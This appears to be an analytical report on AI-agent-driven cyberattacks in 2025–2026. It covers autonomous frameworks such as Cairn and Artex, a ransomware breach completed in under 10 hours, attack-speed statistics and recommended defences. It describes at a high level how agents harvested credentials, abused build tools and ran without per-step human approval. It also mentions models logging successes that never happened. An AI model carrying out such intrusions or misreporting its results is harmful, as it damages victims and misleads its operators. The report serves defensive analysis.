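The session is still unusual because AI chose the targets, based on how many systems ran a program, how serious the flaw was and how popular the attack code had become. Nothing in the recovered reasoning concerns who owned the systems or what they contained, so this method would suit only an attacker willing to take any victim. When the attacker wanted a particular victim, a government body in Malaysia, they pursued it manually for several days.

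### The breach in under 10 hours

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agents got much further. An attacker used them to work through a company's network in less than 10 hours and then demanded a ransom.

The attacker got in through an entry point meant for other software, and an agent mapped the services inside. Other agents searched the company's stored code for passwords programmers had left there. Those passwords gave access to the system that held the company's administrative credentials. The attacker then used the company's software-building tools to obtain keys to its cloud accounts. An attempt to plant backdoors failed because the company had protected the relevant files against unapproved changes. With the stolen keys, the attacker could use the company's AI services to continue the attack at the company's expense.

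Part of the evidence for AI's role is what the attacker said during the ransom negotiations. This is weak evidence by itself, because someone demanding money has a reason to sound formidable. But the investigators also found parallel calls to several AI agents, files used to pass notes between agents, and scripts they were highly confident AI had written. These traces are good evidence that the attacker used agents, but weaker evidence of whether a person or an agent made each decision.

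The attack was level 3, although the article says that a human attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", which could easily suggest level 4. A diagram caption in an early copy, Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, states more precisely that the attacker "sets objectives and makes consequential decisions", while the agents execute, share results and adapt. The attacker also told an agent to write an 80-page report on the weaknesses it had exploited. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) quotes, from CSO Online, an outside analyst who reached much the same view and called the attack "a human-directed intrusion".

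The attack used more than 50 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. That count reflects the attack's variety rather than its difficulty, because the catalogue includes routine actions such as listing the services on a network. Cruz and colleagues say the attacker needed no new flaw or elite methods.

They estimated that the same work would normally take human operators about two weeks. How much faster the agents were depends on which hours one counts:

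- Two weeks of work is ten eight-hour days, or 80 hours. The agents were therefore at least 8 times faster in working hours.
- Two weeks on the calendar is 336 hours, which makes the agents about 34 times faster.

The first figure is better for comparing how quickly people and agents work. The second matters more to the victim, who had less than half a day to notice this intruder instead of the two weeks a human would have taken.

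Neither ratio measures the labour saved. Cruz and colleagues compared the attack to a coordinated effort by several red teams, groups of specialists who attack a company with its permission to test its defences. If that meant two teams of four people, the work would take 640 person-hours, or 64 times the single attacker's 10 hours. But they don't say how big the teams would be, and nobody carried out the same attack by hand, so all of these ratios depend on an expert guess.

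### How much faster agents enter commands

In the agent campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman described in November, agents entered a command every 1.4 seconds, compared with every 23.9 seconds for people. The agents were about 17 times as fast, so the figure in The Jerusalem Post's headline, *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*, is correct.

The figures in the article's explanation are inconsistent. It says that agents entered more than 800 commands in 140 minutes, "or one every 1.4 seconds", but 800 commands in 140 minutes is one every 10.5 seconds. At one every 1.4 seconds, they would have entered 6,000.

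Both numbers can still be right if they measure different things. According to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, 23.9 seconds is the median gap between commands. If the 1.4 seconds is also a median, the agents probably entered commands in quick bursts and then paused, perhaps while a scan finished. A few long pauses raise the average a lot but hardly affect the median. Faisal also says that the 800 were unique commands, so any repeats would lower the average gap.

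A 17-fold difference in these gaps doesn't make the whole attack 17 times faster. Suppose a person spends half an attack entering commands and reading the results, and the other half waiting for scans and downloads. If an agent does the first half 17 times faster and the waiting takes as long as before, the whole attack is only about 1.9 times faster. An agent may also enter many commands that achieve nothing. The longest campaign Faisal mentions lasted 12 days and had more than 8,000 commands, or roughly one every two minutes around the clock.

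The comparison comes from more than 10 campaigns between July and September 2026, against targets including governments, manufacturers and schools. In each, the attackers handed over to an agent only after they had broken into a web application and planted a small program that let them send commands. The agents could look for credentials, gain more privileges and move between systems. When something failed, the agents changed their approach without waiting for instructions, and in one case they rewrote code to map a victim's payment systems.

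The Jerusalem Post reported that attackers edited their instructions to the agents in real time, and that people rather than fully autonomous AI were still behind most attacks. These campaigns fall between levels 2 and 3 because the agents did more than follow single orders, but people had already gained access for them and kept directing them.

### The October espionage campaign

Between these reports, on 15 October, Unit 42 published *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026), which describes a campaign to spy on governments' Linux systems using custom malware, hidden programs on web servers and advanced credential theft.

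"AI-powered" could describe any of the four levels. An attacker who used a chatbot to help write the malware would be at level 1, and one who gave an agent a goal and left it to work alone would be at level 4. The methods in the summary don't show the level either, because people were using all of them before AI agents existed. Custom malware suggests someone prepared tools for the job, but a person or a model could have written them. The summary alone therefore gives no basis for placing the campaign on the scale or for calling it fully AI-driven.

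### Twenty-five operations with Cairn

The strongest case for level 4 is the campaign that Unit 42 reported on 12 November. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn, the free agent framework, to run 25 operations against at least 19 organizations. They gained access to or took data from 10 of them, often after entering little more than a web address and a one-line goal, according to *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026).

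Cairn runs a model in the usual agent loop and records each result as a new fact. The loop continues until the model determines that it has met the goal or runs out of options, or until the operator stops it. The shortest operation took 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours. No step requires a person's approval, which is the main difference from GTG-1002.

The attackers got into a US teachers' union through a flaw in account creation, and the framework recorded access to more than a million members' records. At a semiconductor company, they guessed a password and created new administrator accounts. They also obtained dozens of working credentials from an industry standards body and overwrote a document its members were voting on.

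Changing the document was odd for a campaign that Unit 42 thinks, with moderate confidence, was gathering intelligence for China, because it would have gained a spy very little and could have revealed the intrusion. A person approving each step might have prevented the change, though it isn't known whether it came from the model or the operator.

Ten out of 19 is a much higher share than GTG-1002's four out of about 30, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The 10 include every organization where the attackers got access or data, even a defence-policy programme where they got about 500 user records through a registration page open to anyone. The figure of a million records at the union comes from the framework's own log. Models have recorded successes that never happened, as Claude did for GTG-1002, so an attacker's log is less reliable than the victim's records would be.

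A success rate for each operation can't be calculated either, because researchers couldn't link every operation to a specific target, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). The article also says that "human operators" ran the 25 operations. This is compatible with Unit 42's word "autonomously", since people launched the operations and a model chose the steps.

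People also did a good deal of work around the agent. They chose the targets, mostly semiconductor companies, defence organizations and human rights groups. They had modified Cairn and given it a set of attack skills that the public version lacks. In one operation against a semiconductor equipment supplier, they started the agent with the addresses of the company's remote-access systems and some shared passwords, so somebody had already gathered intelligence on the company. When one model failed against a target, they sometimes tried again with a stronger one.

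Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, quotes Piazza as saying that such tools let attackers "hit more targets faster". Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team ran the whole campaign, which included attempted attacks on 19 organizations within two weeks. The attackers targeted familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and old, unpatched flaws. In Unit 42's view, AI increased the number and scope of the attacks but didn't make them more complex. The attackers also didn't need the best AI available, since they used the open Chinese models DeepSeek and Zhipu GLM.

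### Was any attack fully AI-driven?

The table shows what people did before, during and after each attack. It leaves out the October campaign because that campaign's summary doesn't include these details.

| Case | Before the agent started | While it ran | Afterwards | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 framework | Built the agents and the simulation | Gave "minimal input" | Nothing, as it was a test | About 3 or 4, simulated |
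| Zealot | Built the agents, planted flaws, set the goal | Broke some unproductive loops | Nothing, as it was a test | Just below 4, simulated |
| Session of 7 May 2026 | Set up the agent and gave it a task | Gave no instruction that investigators recovered | Had nothing to use | 4, but never got in |
| Breach in under 10 hours | Prepared the agents and set objectives | Made the important decisions | Demanded a ransom | 3 |
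| Campaigns of July to September | Broke in and planted a program | Edited the agents' instructions | Not reported | Between 2 and 3 |
| Cairn operations | Chose targets and goals, modified the software | Could stop the agent | Sometimes retried with another model | Probably 4 for some, 3 for the campaign |

Only the Cairn operations are plausible examples of successful attacks at level 4, and whether they qualify depends on what counts as one attack. If each operation counts as an attack, then any in which the model went from a web address to stolen records with no further instruction was fully AI-driven in the strict sense. Some of the 25 operations probably fit that description, but only their complete logs could confirm it. If the whole campaign counts as one attack, it doesn't qualify, because people kept choosing new targets and changing models between attempts.

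The starting point also matters. The operation that began with an equipment supplier's shared passwords may have needed no further help, but a person had already done part of the reconnaissance. If human work before the start doesn't count, almost any attack could qualify as run by AI alone, as long as people did the hard parts first. An operation that began with only a web address is much better evidence of what AI can do by itself.

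These cases came after Unit 42's reported claim in January 2026, so they could not have supported it then. The first known session that might have run without people dates from May 2026, and the first successes of this kind from August or September. When the claim was made, the best-known attack was still GTG-1002, which was at level 3.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had forecast that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely by 2027, according to AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*. The Cairn operations don't contradict that forecast, because attacks that depend on weak passwords and old flaws aren't very advanced. They do suggest that simple attacks can be fully automated well before advanced ones, and an organization with weak passwords is vulnerable to simple attacks.

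## Have attacks become faster and more frequent?

Attacks had probably become more frequent by autumn 2026, and attackers were using AI in more of them. The evidence on speed is weaker. The fastest data thefts became much faster in 2025, but the typical one apparently took about as long as before. Nobody has measured how much of either change AI caused.

If attacks had become widely automated, the change should be visible in totals like these, not only in a few striking cases such as the Cairn operations.

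### The fall from 285 to 72 minutes

The best-known figure on speed comes from Unit 42's own investigations. In its February 2026 incident response report, Palo Alto Networks wrote that the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025 went from first compromise to confirmed data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes in 2024.

The 72-minute figure is the first quartile, meaning that a quarter of the cases took that long or less. The median was two days, which is also the average the company gave for 2024 when it announced its 25-minute laboratory attack. Both two-day figures look rounded and may be different kinds of average, but there is no sign in them that the typical theft became faster.

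The share of cases that reached exfiltration within an hour rose only slightly, from 19 percent in 2024 to 22 percent in 2025. The fastest quarter of cases took up to 285 minutes in 2024 and up to 72 minutes in 2025. Because 19 percent of cases already took under an hour in 2024, the share that took 72 minutes or less rose by at most about 6 percentage points, to 25 percent. The cutoff for the fastest quarter fell so far because few thefts in 2024 took between one and five hours, so a small increase in the share of very fast thefts was enough to move it across that gap.

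The publicity made the change sound broader. Palo Alto Networks wrote in its press release that attackers were using AI throughout the attack lifecycle, "accelerating attack speeds by 4x over the past year", and didn't mention until further down that the figure applied only to the fastest attacks. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* left out that limit and attributed the whole drop in attack time to AI. Its headline also misstates what the 72 minutes measures, because the count starts after the attacker is already inside.

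### How cases enter Unit 42's sample

The report covers more than 750 cases that Unit 42 responded to between 1 October 2024 and 30 September 2025, but Palo Alto Networks labels the speed figures by calendar year. If they come from the same cases, "2025" covers nine months at most. The company doesn't say how many cases the speed figures are based on. It can't have been all of them, because an intrusion without a confirmed theft has no time to exfiltration. If half of the 750 cases involved theft, a change of 6 percentage points would be about 22 cases.

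The sample includes only cases in which an organization asked Unit 42 for help, so it isn't a random sample of victims. It is even less representative of targets, because attacks that failed early are mostly missing. Clients ranged in size from fewer than 50 staff to more than 100,000, and about 65 percent had their headquarters in the United States.

Unit 42 acknowledges a trend toward larger clients with more mature defences, and says it emphasized cases that reveal emerging trends. Its sample may therefore be unrepresentative in different ways each year, which makes year-to-year comparisons less reliable than they would be with a constant bias.

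Unit 42's clients appear to have changed a good deal, judging by the ransom figures. The median first demand rose from $1.25 million in 2024 to $1.5 million in 2025, but fell from 2 percent to 0.55 percent of the victim's apparent annual revenue. Dividing the dollar amount by the percentage gives a revenue of about $63 million in 2024 and $273 million in 2025. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate, but the same calculation for ransoms paid also shows a large increase, from about $45 million to $192 million. Unit 42 suggests that attackers may be asking for a smaller share of revenue to improve their chances of payment. That may be true, but the demands also grew in dollars, so the victims were probably much larger too.

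Larger and better-defended clients could make attacks look faster even if attackers hadn't changed. A company that watches its network closely may catch a slow intruder before any data leaves. That attack has no exfiltration time, so quick thefts make up more of the attacks that do.

The kinds of attack also changed. Data from software-as-a-service (SaaS) applications was relevant to 23 percent of cases in 2025, up from 18 percent in 2024 and 6 percent in 2022. A thief with a stolen login to one of these applications may be able to download its data immediately, without first moving through the company's network.

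A small change in the mix of cases can greatly change a quartile. Suppose thefts from online services always take one hour and thefts from internal networks always take five. If online thefts rise from 24 to 26 percent of cases, the first quartile falls from five hours to one, though neither kind has become faster.

### Stolen logins and the evidence for AI

Unit 42 also found that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90 percent of its investigations. These weaknesses include stolen passwords, hijacked login sessions and accounts with more permissions than their owners need. Identity-based techniques accounted for 65 percent of initial access. An attacker who can log in skips the work of finding and exploiting a flaw, so an attack can be very fast without any AI.

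Identity weaknesses can't fully explain the fall, though. The report has no matching figure for 2024, and if these weaknesses were just as common then, they wouldn't explain why 2025 was different. AI may also have helped attackers get the logins. Unit 42 thinks AI has made phishing messages more convincing, so AI and a weak login system could both speed up the same theft.

Comparing the attacks that used AI with those that didn't would be a more direct test. Unit 42 doesn't make that comparison or say in how many of its cases it found AI. Much of the relevant activity happens on attackers' own machines, which the company says is "beyond our ability to directly observe". Its investigators suspected AI in one ransomware case because the scripts had unusually thorough comments, and in an extortion case because the replies were so consistent in tone and timing.

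Unit 42 had better evidence in a case where an insider used their company's AI assistant to study its systems and write a script to disrupt them. Forensic analysis showed what the insider had asked the assistant to do. The case shows that AI can fill a gap in someone's skills, but it doesn't show that AI has sped up attacks in general.

The report is also inconsistent about how widely attackers had adopted AI. One passage says they moved to "routine operational use" in 2025, while another says they were "still early" in adopting it. AI could well have contributed to the faster thefts, since it can write scripts and fix errors quickly, but the fall from 285 to 72 minutes doesn't measure its contribution.

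### Britain's "marked rise"

Unit 42's caseload can't show whether attacks became more frequent, because it depends on how many organizations hire the firm. Government agencies have a wider view, and several published warnings or figures in autumn 2026.

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post published on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent frameworks, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems.

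The NCSC seems to have observed attackers using AI rather than inferred it from the number of attacks. Martin reported that the agency named Artex as the framework receiving the most attention and listed five others, including Cairn. These frameworks are noisy on a network, which makes them easy to detect. Attackers who use AI more quietly would be harder to count, so the agency may be missing some.

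Neither article gives a number of attacks, so "marked" could mean a 50% rise or a tenfold one. A rise in AI-assisted attacks also doesn't necessarily mean a rise in total attacks, because attackers may only have switched tools. If 5 of 100 attacks use AI one month and 40 of 100 do a few months later, AI-assisted attacks have risen eightfold while the total hasn't changed.

Three weeks earlier, on 3 November, the same agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

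Both statements can be right, because attacks using AI could have risen since September even if exploitation as a whole has not risen as fast as the discovery of flaws. The warning also accompanied the NCSC's annual review, which covers the year to 31 August and so ends just before the rise began. In that review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says only that AI is "already beginning to reshape" the threat.

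Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, offered some support for the November post, saying that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. Johnson also reports Loui's account of an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, in which a person picked the target and gave an agent only rudimentary instructions. The agent found a way in and exploited it within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike, like Palo Alto Networks, sells defences, and its count of groups doesn't measure how many attacks they carry out.

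### Japan's 830 reports

Japan has the most detailed figures. Its Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The table's figures come from the commission's Japanese-language summary, *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data Through Unauthorized Access*, except for the daily rates, which are calculated from the summary's totals.

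| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting more than 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate nearly doubled between April and September, then rose fivefold in October. Very large leaks increased too, so the surge wasn't limited to trivial cases. The totals leave out most financial and telecommunications companies, which report through other authorities, as well as public bodies. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the real scale could therefore be larger.

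But the number of reports can differ from the number of intrusions. A company and the contractor handling its data may both report the same event, and companies must also report possible leaks they haven't confirmed. The dates show when the commission received the reports, so some October reports may concern earlier break-ins.

One attack can also produce many reports. On 13 November, attackers hit KARTE, a service that Plaid provides to other businesses, and caused breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of those companies filed a report, this attack alone would add more reports than the 2,094 the commission received between April and mid-October.

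Private counts are much lower. The same Jiji Press article says MM Research Institute, a Japanese research firm, counted 237 breach cases in all of November. Of these, 52 were at providers of online business services, which had fewer than 10 cases a month until the summer. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), a Turkish article, reports 193 incidents in October, up 138 percent from September. That is less than a quarter of the reports the commission received in the first 16 days of the month alone.

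Both kinds of count show a steep rise in October, so the rise was probably real. But the number of separate intrusions may have risen less than the commission's figures suggest, perhaps by a factor closer to the 2.4 in Haberler's count than to five.

AI's role in the Japanese surge is an inference. The commission's summary doesn't mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that many of the breaches "are thought to be engineered" with AI tools, but doesn't name a source or give evidence. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office raised AI only as a possibility when it discussed how attackers had researched and entered their targets, according to ScanNetSecurity's *Similar Cyberattacks May Continue* (2026, in Japanese). ITmedia's *Government Warns Businesses After Repeated Data Leaks* (2026, also in Japanese) reports that the office also found several cases that apparently resulted from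 inadequate basic security.

Poor security probably explains why those organizations were vulnerable, but not why so many reports came in October. AI better explains the timing, since attackers elsewhere had begun using agents widely in the preceding weeks, and agents can search many companies for old weaknesses. Attacks on a few shared providers could also explain much of the jump. Publicity may have added to it, if companies read about other breaches, checked their own systems and found intruders they had missed.

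### The FBI's two warnings

On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about Artex, the framework that the NCSC named 11 days later. Attackers had used Artex since at least August 2026 against financial, government, technology and other organizations in several countries, according to Metro Puerto Rico's *FBI alerta sobre nueva amenaza de ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* (2026).

The FBI had identified a specific AI tool and published indicators that could help organizations detect it. This is much stronger evidence of AI use than a rise in total breaches. The newspaper gives no count of attacks or victims, so the FBI's alert supports the view that AI-run attacks were spreading but doesn't show how common they had become.

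The FBI also said that Artex lets people with limited technical knowledge attack several targets at once. This is close to Unit 42's January claim about skill, but it describes only what the tool makes possible. Martin reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups had adopted Artex, so some of its users were quite skilled.

On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. The warning covers particular campaigns, so it can't show what share of all attacks on infrastructure involve AI.

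### Attempts, intrusions and damage

These sources measure different things, though coverage often calls all of them "attacks". An attempt is any effort to get into a system, an intrusion is an attempt that succeeds, and damage is what the victim and the people whose data it holds lose as a result.

AI is likely to increase attempted attacks more than successful intrusions or damage, because agents reduce the effort each attempt takes. Suppose attackers go from 1,000 attempts a month to 10,000, while the share that succeed falls from 5 percent to 1 percent because they choose the extra targets less carefully. Intrusions would then only double, from 50 to 100. If most of the new victims are small, damage may rise by even less.

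Harm can increase even if attacks don't become more frequent. The attack on KARTE was a single intrusion that affected about 2,200 companies. Another intrusion at a similar provider could do more harm than thousands of failed attempts.

The NCSC's "marked rise" seems to combine attempts and intrusions, since it covers incidents whose effects range from outages to compromise. Japan's figures are closer to a count of intrusions, though they count affected companies rather than break-ins and include suspected leaks. Unit 42's cases are nearly all serious intrusions, so they are little help in estimating how many attempts fail.

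Damage is the hardest to measure. The widely reported total of 260 million people affected in Japan is about twice the country's population, because many people appear in it more than once. An exposed email address also counts the same as an exposed medical record.

Unit 42's figures on extortion are mixed. The median ransom payment rose from $267,500 in 2024 to $500,000 in 2025, but the victims were apparently larger, and payments fell from 0.6 to 0.26 percent of their revenue. Attackers encrypted files in 78 percent of extortion cases, down from 92 percent. A company that can still use its files may suffer less disruption, even if the attackers took the same data. These figures don't measure total damage, and they all predate the autumn surge.

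### Was the change visible in January 2026?

Very little of the evidence that attacks have become faster and more frequent was available when Unit 42 reportedly announced a new era in January 2026. Unit 42 had the GTG-1002 campaign, the cases it had handled up to September 2025, and signs that the fastest thefts were getting faster. The government warnings of a rise in AI-run attacks all came later. The NCSC dated the rise from September 2026, and the FBI found Artex in use from August.

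The Japanese figures support the same conclusion. The commission received 1,256 reports in fiscal 2025, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, according to Nippon.com. That is about 105 a month. Reports could have risen somewhat by early 2026, but they can't have surged as they did in October. From April to September 2026, the commission received 1,264 reports, slightly more than in the whole previous fiscal year.

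By the autumn of 2026, agents had clearly become more capable, and attackers were using free frameworks to run them. The January claim therefore fits that period much better than the month when Unit 42 reportedly made it. A correct forecast deserves some credit, but according to the summary, Unit 42 claimed that a new era had already begun.

### What would settle AI's share

Measuring AI's share would first require a better count of attacks. Researchers could follow the same large, random sample of organizations every month and record attempts, intrusions and losses separately. They would need to link reports of the same break-in, so that an attack on a provider counted as one intrusion with many victims. To help track attempts, they could also leave decoy systems unchanged for years and see whether attackers probe them more often.

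Investigators would also have to apply the same standard for evidence of AI use in every case. Tidy comments in a script should count for less than traces of a known framework or records of what an attacker asked a model to do. AI companies could match their logs to victims' records, but nobody has such logs for models that attackers run on their own machines.

This would give the share of attacks that use AI, not the share that AI causes. Suppose attacks rise from 100 to 300 a month, and 150 of the 300 use AI. If attackers would have carried out all 150 without AI, then AI caused none of the increase. If they would have carried out none of the 150 without it, AI caused 150 of the 200 extra attacks, or 75 percent.

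To narrow that range, researchers could compare how often the same groups attacked before and after they adopted agents. They could also compare these groups with others that hadn't adopted agents over the same months, though early adopters may be more ambitious. If attacks rose soon after a new framework was released, but only on the kinds of system it handles well, AI would be a likely cause.

Unit 42 could answer part of the question about speed from its own files. It could publish the full range of exfiltration times and the number of cases measured. It could also compare attacks with and without evidence of AI, matching cases that began in the same way and involved clients of similar size.

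## What defences were recommended, and how well do they fit the threat?

No text of the January claim has turned up, so the defences Unit 42 recommended with it are unknown. Palo Alto Networks gave plenty of other advice between December 2025 and November 2026. It advised companies to let AI agents run most of their defence, and repeated the familiar advice to install updates quickly, protect logins and limit what each account can do. The familiar measures would probably have stopped most of the known attacks. Automation helps most once an intruder is inside.

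### The four principles of December 2025

The advice closest in time to the January claim is in Nichols and Heartfield's post from a month earlier. They proposed four principles: precise detection, protection of AI systems, observability and agent-run security operations.

Detection software blocks activity that resembles an attack. If it is too sensitive, it also blocks legitimate work. Nichols and Heartfield warned that this problem "compounds at machine speed", because software that acts within seconds can make many mistakes before anyone notices.

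Companies also have to protect their own AI systems. A company's AI agent may be able to read email or query databases, so an intruder who takes it over or tricks it gains the same abilities. Companies need to know what each agent can access and watch for unusual use.

Nichols and Heartfield used "observability" to mean connecting events that look harmless one at a time. Their example was GTG-1002, whose operators split the attack into small, innocent-looking requests across many Claude sessions. Anthropic could see those sessions, but the victims could not. They would have seen logins, database queries and file transfers on their own systems. Palo Alto Networks' February incident response report has better evidence for the principle. In 87 percent of cases, investigators had to combine at least two sources of evidence to establish what had happened, and in complex cases as many as ten.

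In agent-run security operations, AI agents take over most of a SOC's work. They decide which alerts deserve attention (triage), investigate them, repair the damage and search for intruders who haven't set off any alert. Nichols and Heartfield gave no test results for this or for the other principles.

### More practical advice in 2026

In February, Palo Alto Networks gave much more specific instructions. To counter faster attacks, it told companies to automatically install fixes for critical flaws on any internet-facing machine. Attackers start scanning for a new flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement, according to Unit 42's research. Scanning only finds vulnerable machines, but exploitation can follow within a day.

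Much of the February advice was about logins. Palo Alto Networks recommended passkeys or hardware keys for administrators, executives and developers. A passkey is a cryptographic key on the user's device that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything reusable. Passkeys don't help if an attacker steals the token showing that someone has already logged in, so the company also advised shorter sessions and repeated checks during them.

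Palo Alto Networks also recommended ending permanent administrator rights. Staff would request them for a particular job and lose them afterwards, so a thief who stole the account at another time would gain little. Unit 42 analysed more than 680,000 cloud identities and found that 99 percent had excessive permissions. Limits like these are part of zero trust, a design that checks every user, device and request each time. The company conceded that zero trust is complex to achieve but said that even small gains make it harder for an intruder to move around.

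The company recommended confirming requests involving payments, password resets or remote hiring through a separate channel, such as a call to a known phone number. This suits the threat well because the real finance director won't confirm a fraudulent request, however convincing AI has made the email.

In an April guide for defenders, Palo Alto Networks (2026) said attackers would outpace any organization whose average times to detect and respond were not in "low single-digit minutes". The guide also predicted a move from AI-assisted to AI-driven attacks, although Unit 42 had reportedly announced three months earlier that this new era had begun.

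The advice became specific to agents in September, after the case in which an attacker used them to get through a company's network in under 10 hours. Unit 42 recommended four measures:

- **Synchronized containment.** The company revokes stolen credentials, ends login sessions, freezes its software-building tools and isolates cloud accounts all at once. The attacker's agents had set up several overlapping ways to get back in, so closing one at a time would have left the others open.
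- **Control of the company's own AI services.** It lists every model and access key, and limits how much each can be used and by whom. The attacker had used the victim's AI services to continue the attack.
- **Detection of agent behaviour.** Staff look for bursts of requests, many logins in parallel and rapid alternation between refused and accepted requests, which suggests that software is trying one thing after another.
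- **Protected code.** Nobody can change important files without approval from several people.

The case directly supports the last measure, because such a control stopped the attacker from planting backdoors. Unit 42 gave no comparable evidence for the other three.

The traces that Dekel and Fakterman described in November can also help defenders recognize an agent, and the agent's rapid pace may be one of those traces. An attacker could slow the agent down to look human, but it would then lose some of the speed that makes agents hard to stop.

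### A time budget for stopping a theft

The case for automating the response is that staff may be too slow to stop a theft. The fastest quarter of the data thefts in Unit 42's 2025 cases took 72 minutes or less. Suppose a company's staff take 30 minutes to notice an alert, 30 to investigate it and 20 to disconnect the affected machine from the network. They need 80 minutes, so a thief who takes 72 has the data before they finish.

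The table shows what happens if software takes over some of the steps, assuming it needs one minute to bring an alert to someone's attention, two to investigate the alert and one to isolate the machine.

| Automated steps | Noticing | Investigating | Isolating | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Isolating | 30 | 30 | 1 | 61 |
| Noticing | 1 | 30 | 20 | 51 |
| Noticing and isolating | 1 | 30 | 1 | 32 |
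| All three | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Automating isolation alone leaves 11 minutes to spare. Automating the first step saves more time and may not need AI, since a system that phones whoever is on duty would be enough. Only the last row meets the April target of a few minutes, and it involves no people, so a company that adopts the target is in effect agreeing to let software cut off the company's machines without human approval.

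The example favours the defenders because the 72 minutes start when the attacker gets in, while the staff's time starts with the first alert. If the alert comes 15 minutes into the attack, a 61-minute response ends after 76 minutes and is too late again. If nobody looks at overnight alerts until morning, noticing the attack may take eight hours, and faster isolation saves only 19 minutes of nearly nine hours.

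However, the example makes defence look harder than it usually is, because it uses one of the faster thefts. The median theft took two days, so a team that needs 80 minutes would still be in time to stop most thefts if an alert came early. Tight permissions can also help by slowing the intruder. If they add an hour to a 72-minute theft, it takes 132 minutes, which gives the original team time to stop it.

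#### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm takes half an hour of someone's time if a person investigates first, but if isolation is automatic, somebody loses the use of a machine. Suppose software examines 1,000 harmless but unusual events a day and mistakes 1 percent of them for attacks. It will needlessly isolate 10 machines a day. If each interruption wastes two hours of work, the company loses 20 hours a day. With one real attack a month, there would be about 300 false isolations for each justified one. An error rate of 0.1 percent would reduce that to 30, which is why Nichols and Heartfield emphasise precision so strongly.

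Whether automatic isolation is worthwhile depends on what the software cuts off. The chance that an alert is real, times the loss avoided by acting at once, must be greater than the chance that it is false, times the cost of the interruption. For example, if acting at once avoids a $1 million loss and isolating a laptop costs $200, isolation is worthwhile even when only one alert in 5,000 is real. If freezing every cloud account and all software development costs $100,000, at least one alert in 11 has to be real.

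Synchronized containment is much harder to justify on a weak alert than isolating one laptop. An attacker who learned what triggers it could also set it off deliberately to make the company shut down its own systems. Palo Alto Networks recommended deciding in advance which actions software may take by itself, and testing the sequence of steps before using it. It would be sensible to let software end a suspicious login session automatically, since the user can log in again, but to require a person's approval before it disconnects a hospital's patient records.

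### Does 90 percent automation in attack require 90 percent in defence?

Nichols and Heartfield argue that defenders should match an attacker's 90 percent, but the two figures are shares of different kinds of work, and there is no obvious reason why they should be equal.

A defence can stop an automated attack without being as automated itself. The approval rule in the September case blocked the agents' backdoors regardless of how quickly the agents worked. Once a company has fixed a flaw, an agent's repeated attempts to exploit it will fail, just as a person's would.

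Mistakes by their AI agents also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose agent fails against 390 of 400 organizations still has ten victims. A defender's agent makes its mistakes on the defender's own systems, so it needs to be much more accurate.

The argument is stronger on volume. Suppose a SOC receives 100 alerts a day and spends 30 minutes on each. That is 50 hours of work, or about six analysts. If attackers' agents push the number to 1,000, the SOC needs more than 60 analysts, or software to handle 900 of the alerts. That would be 90 percent automation, but the figure depends on the tenfold rise in alerts, not on how much of each attack AI ran. If alerts only doubled, automating half of the work would be enough.

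Unit 42's specialists drew different conclusions from the prospect of more attacks. In Unit 42's July article, Andy Piazza recommended more emphasis on prevention, so that fewer attacks reach the SOC. Richard Emerson thought organizations would have to "combat AI with AI", because fully autonomous attacks would eventually be too fast for people alone. He also wanted defenders to understand how their agents reason, so that they could spot mistakes and take over when an agent failed. Agents might therefore reduce the number of analysts a SOC needs, but it would still need skilled ones.

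Ordinary scripts can already alert staff and isolate a machine, so agents would add most to the investigation, where someone has to judge what scattered evidence means. A company could get from 80 minutes to 32 without any agents.

### Is good basic practice enough?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. The agency has no products to sell, and it reached this view after attacks had begun to rise.

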